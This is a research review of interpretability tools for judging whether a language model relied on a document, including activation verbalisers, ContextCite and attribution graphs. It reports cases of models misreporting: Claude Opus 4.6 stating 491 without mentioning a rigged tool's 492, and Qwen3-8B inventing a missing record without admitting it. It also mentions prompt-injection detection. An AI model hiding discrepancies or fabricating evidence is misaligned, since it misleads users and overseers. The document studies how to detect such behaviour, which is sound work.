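Anthropic invited an outside interpretability researcher to publicly review the original work. The reviewer was impressed by the prompt-injection case because the transcript did not obviously suggest that the model had suspected an attack. But the reviewer considered the lens better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them, and wanted more data on its false positives. This seems right for the question of whether a model used a document. A readout can suggest that the model distrusted the document, but an investigator needs an intervention to find out whether the distrust affected what the model did.

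### Descriptions in ordinary language

A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in several short paragraphs rather than a list of words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method, which uses two language models. The *verbaliser* starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt with one activation inserted in place of a word, and writes a description. The *reconstructor*, made from the lower layers of another copy, uses only the description to produce an approximation of the activation.

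If h is the activation and z is the description that the verbaliser writes for it, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The researchers report success as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Before the main training, both models learn from summaries of text that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote while imagining what a language model would attend to in that text. This brings them to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, and the finished systems reach 0.6–0.8. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in a description are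 true. It means that the reconstructions capture 70% of the variation among activations.

Nobody has to supply the right answer for any activation, so the descriptions can contain things the researchers did not expect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

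Researchers can also use descriptions to run a causal test. When the model was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. Someone could try the same with a page about Berlin by editing the description to mention Munich. In a case with a rigged calculator, the researchers also checked the descriptions against a separate map of the model's internal steps.

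### False claims in the descriptions

The descriptions often contain *confabulations*, plausible details that are not true. Some are easy to catch because they concern the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract and judge their claims about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Most false claims were like this one, related to the subject but wrong about the particulars. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about names, details or quotations.

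The researchers also compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens in each passage. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once, so the researchers read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to repeated claims. This is sensible, but the repetitions aren't independent evidence. The same verbaliser writes all the descriptions from activations that share most of their context, so a mistake it tends to make could also recur.

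These results are discouraging for someone checking whether a model used a record. A description might reliably show that the model was processing a blood test, but the test's value is the kind of detail that verbalisers get wrong.

It isn't clear whether longer training makes the problem worse. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) studied three families of open models and found that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Its proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, limited the increase by having the reconstructor model the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single best guess. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead used a separate model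 to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims but became vague. Doing it only briefly at the end made the claims more accurate with little loss of detail.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal itself. A description can pick out the right activation even if what it says about the activation is wrong, just as a host can direct everyone's attention to the right guest by calling her "the doctor by the window" even if she is a dentist. Similarly, the reconstructor might learn that a certain false phrase goes with a certain activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to reliably test any single claim.

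People can check the claims above against the text, but they can't check a statement such as "the model is relying on the page" that way. Such a statement may also be wrong in a way that is harder to notice, because a page in the input leaves traces in the activation whether or not the model relies on it. The verbaliser is a language model, and from those traces it could infer that the input includes a page about Germany's capital and add the plausible remark that the model is relying on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could make inferences that go beyond what the activation encodes.

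### The page, the model or the verbaliser

*Activation oracles* are similar tools that answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains them to answer questions about a model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations in the text. This last task directly rewards the oracle for recovering nearby input.

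One can test whether such tools reveal anything beyond the input by giving a model the text without the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) did this for two earlier verbalisers in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* The verbalisers had to answer questions about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. The better verbaliser, LIT, answered 64% of the questions correctly from a Llama model's activations, and the same Llama model also scored 64% when given only the text and the question. With a Ministral model, LIT scored 61% and the text-only baseline scored 68%.

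The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from the reconstructed text. On most of the tasks, this worked about as well as LIT. A verbaliser could therefore do well on these tests by recovering the input and answering from its own memory.

To separate the two models' knowledge, the team invented people and their attributes and trained only the model under study on their biographies. Neither verbaliser answered any question about these people correctly. In the reverse experiment, only the verbaliser had learned the biographies, so a faithful reading of the activations would have contained none of the facts. LIT still gave the "correct" attribute in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses may explain part of this, but probably not the higher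 scores.

If a description says that the model represents the capital as Berlin, that fact may have come from the page, the model's memory or the verbaliser's own memory. When the model reads a patient's record, the verbaliser might add a typical test result that was in neither the record nor the model's internal state.

Asking an oracle directly about a document is also risky because the question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles and found that simple rewording changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass an electronic lock, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. If an oracle doesn't report a concept, the activation may still contain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with such blind spots for particular concepts.

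*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a formal framework to identify when reading a model's activations can beat reading the transcript. This is possible only when the activations hold something that the input does not, such as a secret that developers trained into the model. A document given to the model is already in the input, so an investigator gains nothing by recovering its text from the activations. The investigator needs to learn from them how the model treated the document.

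Some evidence suggests that verbalisers can provide this kind of information. Bazzani and Mossing gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool it needed was broken. They kept the cases in which the model made up the missing record without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations at the invented passage included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the record as fake. A test for such language flagged descriptions of honest transcripts only about 1% of the time. The detection rate varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use it to compare versions of their method. Still, a warning that a model has invented its evidence would be useful even if it worked only some of the time.

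They also found that Qwen3-8B could identify a writer's native language or the period of a book more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. So the descriptions brought out information that the model had but could not easily report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone. Whether a verbaliser adds anything therefore depends partly on how much the model it is compared with can infer from the text.

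### Whether the answer would have changed

For evidence use, the most relevant test is whether these tools can predict what a model would have done with different input. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used three activation-based tools, including natural language autoencoders, to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, and compared these predictions with ones made from the transcript alone. None of the tools improved on the transcript in either of the models tested, even after another AI model had spent a night optimising how to use them. The same kinds of tools did help to detect behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

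The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour that resulted. But among the cases where the edit did change the behaviour, only 0.6% had a description that explicitly said one caused the other. A predictor had to guess at the connection from the presence of both.

Bazzani and Mossing obtained a similar result with misleading hints. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square. The hint had caused the mistake if the model now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the verbaliser's descriptions of the activation at the last square and tried to identify which mistakes the hint had caused. Its success improved early in the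 verbaliser's training and then stopped improving. Changes that made the descriptions better in other respects did not help.

An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues covered only whether the squares marked correct answers, which depends on the text alone. To tell whether a hint changed the answer, one must also know what the model would have answered without it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about this. That would not be surprising, since the activations come from a run that included the hint, and answering doesn't require the model to compute what it would have answered otherwise. To find out which mistakes the hints had caused, the researchers themselves had to remove the squares and run the model again.

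## Measuring which parts of the input an answer depends on

Removing the black squares and running the model again is a small experiment on the input. *Context attribution* extends this experiment to a whole document by scoring each sentence or passage on how much it contributed to a statement in the answer. The scores are evidence about counterfactual dependence. Most attribution methods need only the probabilities the model assigns to its answer.

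In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) tried to find the text that contributed to a model's statement, even if that text does not support the statement. For example, a sentence that the model misread may have led it to make a false claim.

### How ContextCite scores sentences

The obvious method is to delete each sentence in turn and see how far the probability of the answer falls. For a document of 98 sentences, that takes 98 extra runs of the model. ContextCite needs fewer because it deletes many sentences at once:

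1. Software splits the document into *d* sentences and keeps or deletes each one at random, with equal chances.
2. The model reads what is left, followed by the question. The software records the probability *p* that the model now gives to its original answer, without asking for a new one.
3. The software converts *p* into log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which suit a linear model better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit.
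4. After 32 or more such runs, the software fits a linear model that predicts the log odds from which sentences were present.

The linear model is

predicted log odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where v_j is 1 if sentence *j* was present and 0 if it was not. The weight w_j is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimise

average of (actual − predicted log odds)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

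The second term, called the lasso penalty, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength. Without it, 32 runs could not determine 98 weights. The penalty works well if only a few sentences matter, which was usually the case in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests. They called a sentence relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. For 95% of statements, at most 11 sentences were relevant in news summaries and at most 6 in answers to questions about Wikipedia articles.

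In one example, Llama-3-8B received an article of 98 sentences and a question about the weather in Antarctica in January. From 32 runs, ContextCite gave weights of 58.1 and 33.9 to two sentences about temperatures at McMurdo Station and on the Antarctic Peninsula, and the next highest weight was 3.06. The model answered that January temperatures at McMurdo range from −26°C to −3°C, but the article gives −26°C as the average for August. One of the two high weights therefore pointed to a sentence that the model had misstated, and a user who checked that sentence would have found the mistake.

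To compare methods, the researchers deleted the sentences each method scored highest and measured how much less probable the answer became. Deleting ContextCite's choices generally reduced the probability more than deleting those based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. When a model had followed a prompt injection in the document, ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time.

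ContextCite can miss evidence that affected the answer through text the model had already written. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," and the document mentions only the year of birth. ContextCite leaves the first sentence in place when it scores the second, so the model can still work out the age after ContextCite deletes the year from the document. The document may then get no credit for the age. The same problem would arise whenever a model copies evidence into its written reasoning before it answers. A sentence in the document can also score low because the model already knew the information in it.

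Scoring an answer this way takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces a successor, AT2, that does most of this computation in advance. AT2 learns one coefficient for each attention head. To score a sentence, it multiplies the attention the sentence receives from the answer in each head by that head's coefficient, then adds up the results. Learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 was about as accurate as scoring each answer with many deletions. It requires access to the attention weights, and because it learns to predict the effects of deletion, it cannot show evidence use any better than deletion does.

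### When passages repeat or complete each other

Suppose an answer depends on two passages, A and B. Its log odds are 10 when the model has the information it needs and 0 when it does not. In the first case, a referral letter and a discharge summary both record a patient's penicillin allergy, and either is enough for the model to give a warning. In the second, one passage gives the patient's weight and the other gives the dose per kilogram, so the model needs both to work out the dose. The last column shows a case in which each passage adds 5 to the log odds.

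| | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds with neither passage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log odds with A only | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Log odds with B only | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Log odds with both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Drop from removing A alone | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Drop from removing both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weight of A in a linear model | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If either passage is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. If both are needed, removing either one causes the full drop of 10, so each appears responsible for all of it.

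A linear model fitted to all four combinations avoids both mistakes but makes another. Leaving out the lasso penalty, the weight of A is the average log odds with A minus the average without it:

either is enough: (10 + 10)/2 − (0 + 10)/2 = 5

both are needed: (0 + 10)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 5

The scores are the same in all three columns, so a user who sees two fives cannot tell whether deleting one passage would leave the answer unchanged, weaken it or destroy it. The difference appears only in the errors of the linear model. With both passages present, the linear model predicts 12.5 in the first case and 7.5 in the second, but the true value is 10 in both.

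Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few random deletions to check its predictions. This check is worth doing because repetition can make scores very small. If any one of *k* passages is enough to produce the answer, the same calculation gives each a weight of 10/2^(k−1). With five such passages, each gets 0.625, and the lasso penalty might reduce that to zero. If a search system finds five pages stating the same fact, all five could therefore get negligible scores.

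The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit, handles repetition better. It averages what a passage adds across all possible orders of introducing the passages, so each of the five would get 2. With two passages, it still gives 5 and 5 whether either is enough or both are needed. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each extra passage. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the exact calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. The paper also states that treating documents as independent is unrealistic when a system has retrieved them all for the same query.

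To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs a separate score for the pair:

interaction = (log odds with both) − (with A only) − (with B only) + (with neither)

This is −10 when either passage is enough, +10 when both are needed, and 0 when their effects add up. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proved a related result. If inputs matter jointly, one number per input cannot correctly predict the effect of every deletion, and the smallest possible total error grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Scores for groups of inputs can be exact if someone finds the right groups.

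Interactions between inputs are hard to find because a document of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and many more groups of three or more. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) made the search practical for about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter, but it still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold by using the fact that when a large group of inputs interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. It kept improving with more runs, while the lasso levelled off.

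It is harder to show that the interactions are correct. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX's results align with human annotations on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators supplied only a set of words, with no relations between them. Overlap with that set cannot confirm whether two facts were interchangeable or both needed.

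### Removing, replacing and duplicating passages

In April 2026, Jain and Vedam, in *CUE-R*, tested how real retrieval systems respond to changes in their evidence. For each question, a search system supplied five passages. The researchers then removed one passage, replaced it with another that did not support the answer, or added a second copy of it. They preferred to alter a passage that the model had named as a source and that HotpotQA marks as supporting the answer, so the effects are probably larger than for a typical passage. These are the shares of questions answered correctly:

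| Model and dataset | Original | One removed | One replaced | One duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 54% | 39% | 37% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | 69% | 48% | 49% | 67% |

When the researchers duplicated a passage in Qwen's input, its accuracy on HotpotQA did not change, but it sometimes cited different passages. With no passages at all, Qwen still answered 22% of the questions correctly from memory.

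The researchers also took 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages, and removed one, the other, or both. They measured the drop in *F1*, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words of an answer match the correct one. Removing the passages separately lowered F1 by 0.205 and 0.186 on average, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. That is more than the sum of the separate drops, 0.391, so their effects were not additive.

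The averages make the interaction look stronger than it usually was. For each question, the researchers compared the loss from removing both passages with the loss from removing whichever single passage caused the larger loss. The difference averaged only 0.046, so in most questions one passage accounted for nearly all of the loss. That passage varied from question to question, which is why the average losses from removing each passage alone are low.

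In 7 of the 51 questions, removing either passage alone did not make the model fail, but removing both did. This is the pattern in the allergy example, where either passage is enough. Jain and Vedam call it complementary and conclude that testing passages singly can understate dependence when the model needs them jointly, but a model that needed both would fail if either were removed. HotpotQA's questions are meant to need two passages, so the low average losses suggest that the model could often do without one of them, perhaps because it remembered the missing fact or guessed it from the other passage.

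### Inputs unlike anything in training

A common objection to these experiments is that the altered input may be unlike anything the model was trained on. Sun and colleagues raise it, citing 2019 work by Sara Hooker and others. If a model becomes less sure of its answer because the text is full of gaps or filler, the drop in probability overstates how much it relied on the missing words. ContextCite is particularly prone to this problem because a typical run deletes half the document, so its scores describe average behaviour on badly damaged documents rather than behaviour on the intact one the user wants to know about.

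Deleting part of a text can also change the meaning of what remains. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a text says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

One way to disturb the input less is to leave the text in place and block attention to the chosen words, as AT2 does, so that the other words keep their positions. This doesn't help in the John and Charlie example, since "he" would still have only John to refer to. Another way is to substitute real text. When Jain and Vedam replaced a passage with a genuine one, accuracy fell about as much as when they removed it. Duplicating a passage also alters the prompt, but it did little or no harm. These results make it unlikely that the losses came merely from disturbing the input. They still describe their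 results as sensitivity to an intervention, not as causal contribution in the strongest sense, because each change also affects the prompt's length and how the model distributes its attention.

Even if ContextCite's scores accurately predict the effects of deletions it was not fitted to, that does not answer the objection, because those deletions produce inputs just as strange as the ones it was fitted to.

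### Gradients and an impossibility theorem

Gradient methods do not delete anything. A gradient measures how fast the answer's score would change if someone slightly altered the vector for one input token. Small changes can be misleading, however. If two passages state the same fact, slightly weakening one may have no effect. *Integrated gradients* therefore averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one:

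score of token *i* = (x_i − x′_i) · average of ∂f/∂x_i along the straight line from x′ to x

Here x_i is the token's vector, x′_i is the vector of a filler token, and *f* is the answer's score. The tokens' scores add up to the difference between the answer's score on the real input and its score on the blank one, a property called *completeness*.

Completeness doesn't let us tell the two cases above apart. Suppose we could fade the passages in gradually by raising *a* and *b* from 0 to 1. The log odds might be 10(a + b − ab) if either passage is enough and 10ab if both are needed. As the two passages fade in together, the gradient for *a* falls from 10 to 0 in the first case and rises from 0 to 10 in the second, so it averages 5 in both.

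Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result about such ambiguity. Their theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and also *linear*. A linear method must treat each input separately whenever the model's output is just a sum of separate functions of the inputs. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

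- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline that the method compares it with includes values outside that neighbourhood.
- The model could be any member of a class flexible enough to include functions built from straight pieces, as neural networks are.

Now take any two ways in which the output might respond to small changes in one input. For example, it might rise or stay flat. Someone tries to tell which is true from the attribution scores alone. *Sensitivity* is the probability of detecting a rise when there is one, and *specificity* is the probability of not reporting a rise when the output is flat, each taken for the least favourable model in the class. The theorem states that

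specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin would do as well as using the scores. The proof works because the scores also depend on how the model behaves far from the current input. Changing the model's behaviour there, while keeping its behaviour near the input fixed, can give a score any value, so a part of the input can score zero and still have a strong effect.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show whether the scores fail on the models people train in practice. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. The experiments did not include language models.

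The theorem doesn't apply directly to ContextCite, because sentences are either present or absent and the weights need not add up to the total effect. In the example with five redundant passages, they add up to 3.125 instead of 10. But the two-passage example shows the same problem on a small scale, since identical scores go with opposite answers about what removing a passage would do.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In their example, detecting whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs takes roughly 20,000 queries for a success rate above 90% with no false alarms. Questions about documents often take fewer queries. A doctor who wants to know whether the model would still give a warning without the discharge summary can delete the summary and run the model again.

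### Attention as an explanation

Attention weights are a convenient measure of importance because the model already computes them, but in 2019 researchers disputed whether they are a good one. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry summarise part of the dispute. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights did not correlate well with other measures of importance, and that one could often change them substantially with little effect on the output. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that the weights helped predict the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients predicted it better. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace that the model's own weights may still explain something even if other weights give the same output.

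Later work suggests that how well attention shows which parts of the input an answer depends on varies by model and by attention head. In the ContextCite experiments, attention averaged over all heads did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for another small model, Phi-3-mini. AT2 did well on both Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini because it had learned which heads to rely on.

### A test where the source is known

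Most tests of attribution methods measure whether the scores predict the effect of removing text, so they cannot show whether removal is a good guide to what the answer depends on. Sun and colleagues instead built cases in which the answer reveals its source. In one, they asked where the football club Newport County is headquartered. From memory, the model would answer "Newport", but one passage places the club in Ankara and another in Calgary. If the model answers "Ankara", a good method should highlight the first passage.

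They used four arrangements: one passage that contradicts memory, one irrelevant passage, two passages that contradict memory and each other, and one irrelevant passage with one contradictory one. The questions came from four datasets, and the five models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers tested four methods:

- *Feature ablation* replaces one token at a time with filler.
- Integrated gradients used a blank input as its starting point and ten steps along the path.
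- The attention method used the most influential head in the last layer.
- *MechLight*, which the team developed, used the attention of whichever head in any layer most favoured one candidate answer over the other.

The first two results columns show how much the five highest scores reduced uncertainty about the source of the answer. The last column shows how highly each method ranked the answer's own token in a single contradictory passage. A value of 1 means the token always came first, and 0.33 corresponds to third place.

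| Method | Document or memory | Which of two documents | Rank of answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | lower than both above | 0.310 |
| Attention | about 9% | lower than both above | 0.147 |

Even the best method left about three-quarters of the uncertainty about whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory. Integrated gradients was second-best at finding the answer's token but helped little in identifying the answer's source. It could locate "Ankara" in the passage without giving much indication of whether the model had taken the answer from there.

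All the methods became less accurate as the text grew longer. On ConflictQA, which has long passages, they often failed to place the answer's token among the ten highest scores. Given two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier one, regardless of which had supplied the answer. These position biases remained when the researchers swapped the passages.

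These are small models giving short answers from a single source, so larger models may give different results. The cases are also easier than many that matter in practice, because anyone who knows what the passages say and what the model has memorized can identify the source from the answer alone. MechLight relies on this because it chooses a head by subtracting the head's contribution to one candidate answer from its contribution to the other, which requires knowing which answer the model gave. If the document agrees with the model's memory, the two candidates are the same, so the difference is zero for every head and MechLight has no basis for choosing one.

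## Tracing the route from the evidence to the answer

Attribution scores connect a passage to an answer but don't show how the model got from one to the other. To find out, researchers also change or trace the activations inside the model, which can let them follow a fact from the passage through particular layers and attention heads to the answer. So far they have done this mainly for answers of one or two words.

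### Activation patching step by step

Take the two pages from the earlier example of activation patching, one naming Berlin as Germany's capital and the other Munich. To trace how the page affects the answer, a researcher would:

1. Give both versions of the page the same number of tokens so that the positions line up.
2. Run the model on each version and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Berlin version again but, at one chosen place, substitute the value saved from the Munich run. This might be the output of one attention head at the last position. The later layers then compute as usual.
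4. Measure how far the answer has moved towards Munich.
5. Repeat for other places in the model.

The usual measure is the model's score for "Berlin" minus its score for "Munich", before it converts the scores into probabilities. If D is this difference, then

share of the effect = (D in the Berlin run − D after patching) / (D in the Berlin run − D in the Munich run)

Suppose D is 4 in the Berlin run, −4 in the Munich run and 1 after patching. The chosen place then carries (4 − 1)/(4 + 4), or about 38%, of the page's effect. The shares for different places don't have to add up to 100%, because the same information may pass through several of them in turn.

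Patching cannot detect anything the two runs share. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying activations from a prompt about Italy's capital into one about France's. This can locate what makes the difference between "Rome" and "Paris", but not what makes the model answer with a city. Comparing a Berlin page with a Munich page likewise won't show how the model identified the page as relevant or whether it treated the page as reliable, and each of those questions needs its own pair of runs.

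A more precise version, *path patching*, changes only what one component passes to one other component. Both versions need a separate run for every place tested. For a 1,000-token page and a 36-layer model, testing every activation in the residual stream would take 36,000 runs. Researchers often use gradients to estimate the results instead. Sharkey and colleagues report that these estimates work well in practice, but caution that gradient methods are sometimes poor approximations.

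### Attribution graphs

With patching, the researcher has to choose where to test. An *attribution graph* is a partial map of which internal features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built such graphs for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The numbers inside an MLP are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a large set of *features*. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 91".

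Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a model that is easier to study but often behaves differently from the original. For the 18-layer model, the two agreed on the most likely next token only half the time, on a test set that left out easy predictions. So for each prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and these corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*. The researchers also freeze attention, so each head keeps the attention weights it had in the original run.

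With these adjustments, the output matches the original exactly and the direct effects between features become simple products:

influence of feature *s* on feature *t* = a_s × w_s→t

Here a_s is how active feature *s* is, and w_s→t is the total strength of the direct connections from *s* to *t*, including those that run through the frozen attention heads. The influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input. In the earlier example, recall added 3 units to "Berlin" and the page added 2, but the model did not store the two amounts separately. An ideal attribution graph would show them as separate contributions and let us trace each one back to the words where it began.

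Real graphs are less complete. Error nodes influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what caused them, so a trace has to stop when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues measure this gap with two scores. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through features, and was 0.61 for the 18-layer model. The *completeness score*, which gives partial credit for explaining most of the inputs to the important nodes, was 0.80. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.62 and a completeness score of about 0.90 for the best of four newer designs, tested on 100 prompts. More than a third of the influence in that design still passes through at least one error node.

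Sometimes the errors hide everything of interest. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious software, the model refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. A badly scanned medical record might cause the same problem.

The graphs also show only active features. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that are normally active but are suppressed when the model recognises a name. If a document changed an answer by suppressing a feature, the standard graph would omit that feature. Comparing the features active with and without the document could reveal it.

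Finally, the adjusted model may reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original, so researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But when the researchers made the same change in the original and adjusted models, the results diverged more with each layer.

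### The calculator that returned 492

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, automated tests showed that the model sometimes ignored wrong or surprising tool outputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one such case. A user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem, whose answer was 491, using a tool that runs code. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the tool's different result. Its standing instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also required it to report results accurately.

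The transcript fits several explanations. The model might have failed to process the tool's output, or noticed the mistake and corrected it without saying so. It might have tried to mislead the user. Or it might have already had an answer and repeated it.

The researchers first read a verbaliser's descriptions of the activations. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 in advance and then looked back at that answer instead of the tool's result. They also mentioned deception and awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

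That conclusion is plausible, but a verbaliser can leave out things that an activation contains, so the lack of any mention of deception in earlier descriptions is weak evidence that the model had no plan. The later mention of deception is also uncertain, because the activation at the answer probably contained traces of both 491 and 492, and the verbaliser could have inferred deception from the mismatch.

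A separate check with an attribution graph showed that features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the model had called the tool. When the model produced its final answer, it attended both to this precomputed answer and to the tool's result, where a feature for "ends in 92" was active. The precomputed answer received more attention and outweighed the tool's result.

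The graph makes it unlikely that the model failed to process the tool's output. The output was present in the activations and had a route to the answer, but a stronger contribution from elsewhere outweighed it. The graph, which is produced by a different method, also supports the verbaliser's account of a precomputed answer. Its features come from a fixed set learned beforehand, so it cannot generate an invented explanation for each activation, as a verbaliser can.

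Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no intervention for this case, so their causal account is an inference from the graph. One could test it by suppressing the "ends with 91" features on the original problem and checking whether the model then reports 492. One could also strengthen the "ends in 92" feature until the answer changes. The amount of strengthening needed would measure how close the model had been to giving a different answer.

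The graph also doesn't show why the precomputed answer received more attention. The model may have judged that the tool was wrong, or it may favour its own answer whenever it has one. Either would produce 491 here, but a user would want only the first kind of model. Repeating the experiment with a correct tool, on problems where the model tends to make arithmetic mistakes, would help distinguish them, because a model that favours its own answers would often ignore the correct result.

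If the tool had worked properly, its result would have matched the model's own answer, a case that is hard to resolve with other methods. An attribution graph has an advantage here because every feature has a position in the text. The graph could show separate contributions from "ends with 91" at the original problem and at the tool's output. But the tool's output comes after the problem, so a feature there could also depend on the precomputed answer. The researcher would have to trace that feature's inputs too, which is possible only where error nodes don't interrupt the trace.

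### Why the model attends to one place and not another

Because the original method freezes attention, it shows what a head carried from one position to another but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues say this made many of their graphs essentially useless. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku read a passage about someone who loved visiting Aunt Sally. The passage ended with the word "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The graph showed only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier.

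The same problem arises when a model copies an answer from a document. A graph for the question about Germany might connect the answer to the word "Berlin" on the page without showing whether the attention head attended to that word because the sentence named the capital or because Berlin is a well-known German city. In the second case, a page about Berlin's nightlife would have led to the same answer.

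In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of attention. A head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the activation at the position it is attending from and the activation at the position it is attending to. If each activation is a sum of features, the product can be multiplied out:

attention score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of a_i × b_j × m_ij + terms for errors and constants

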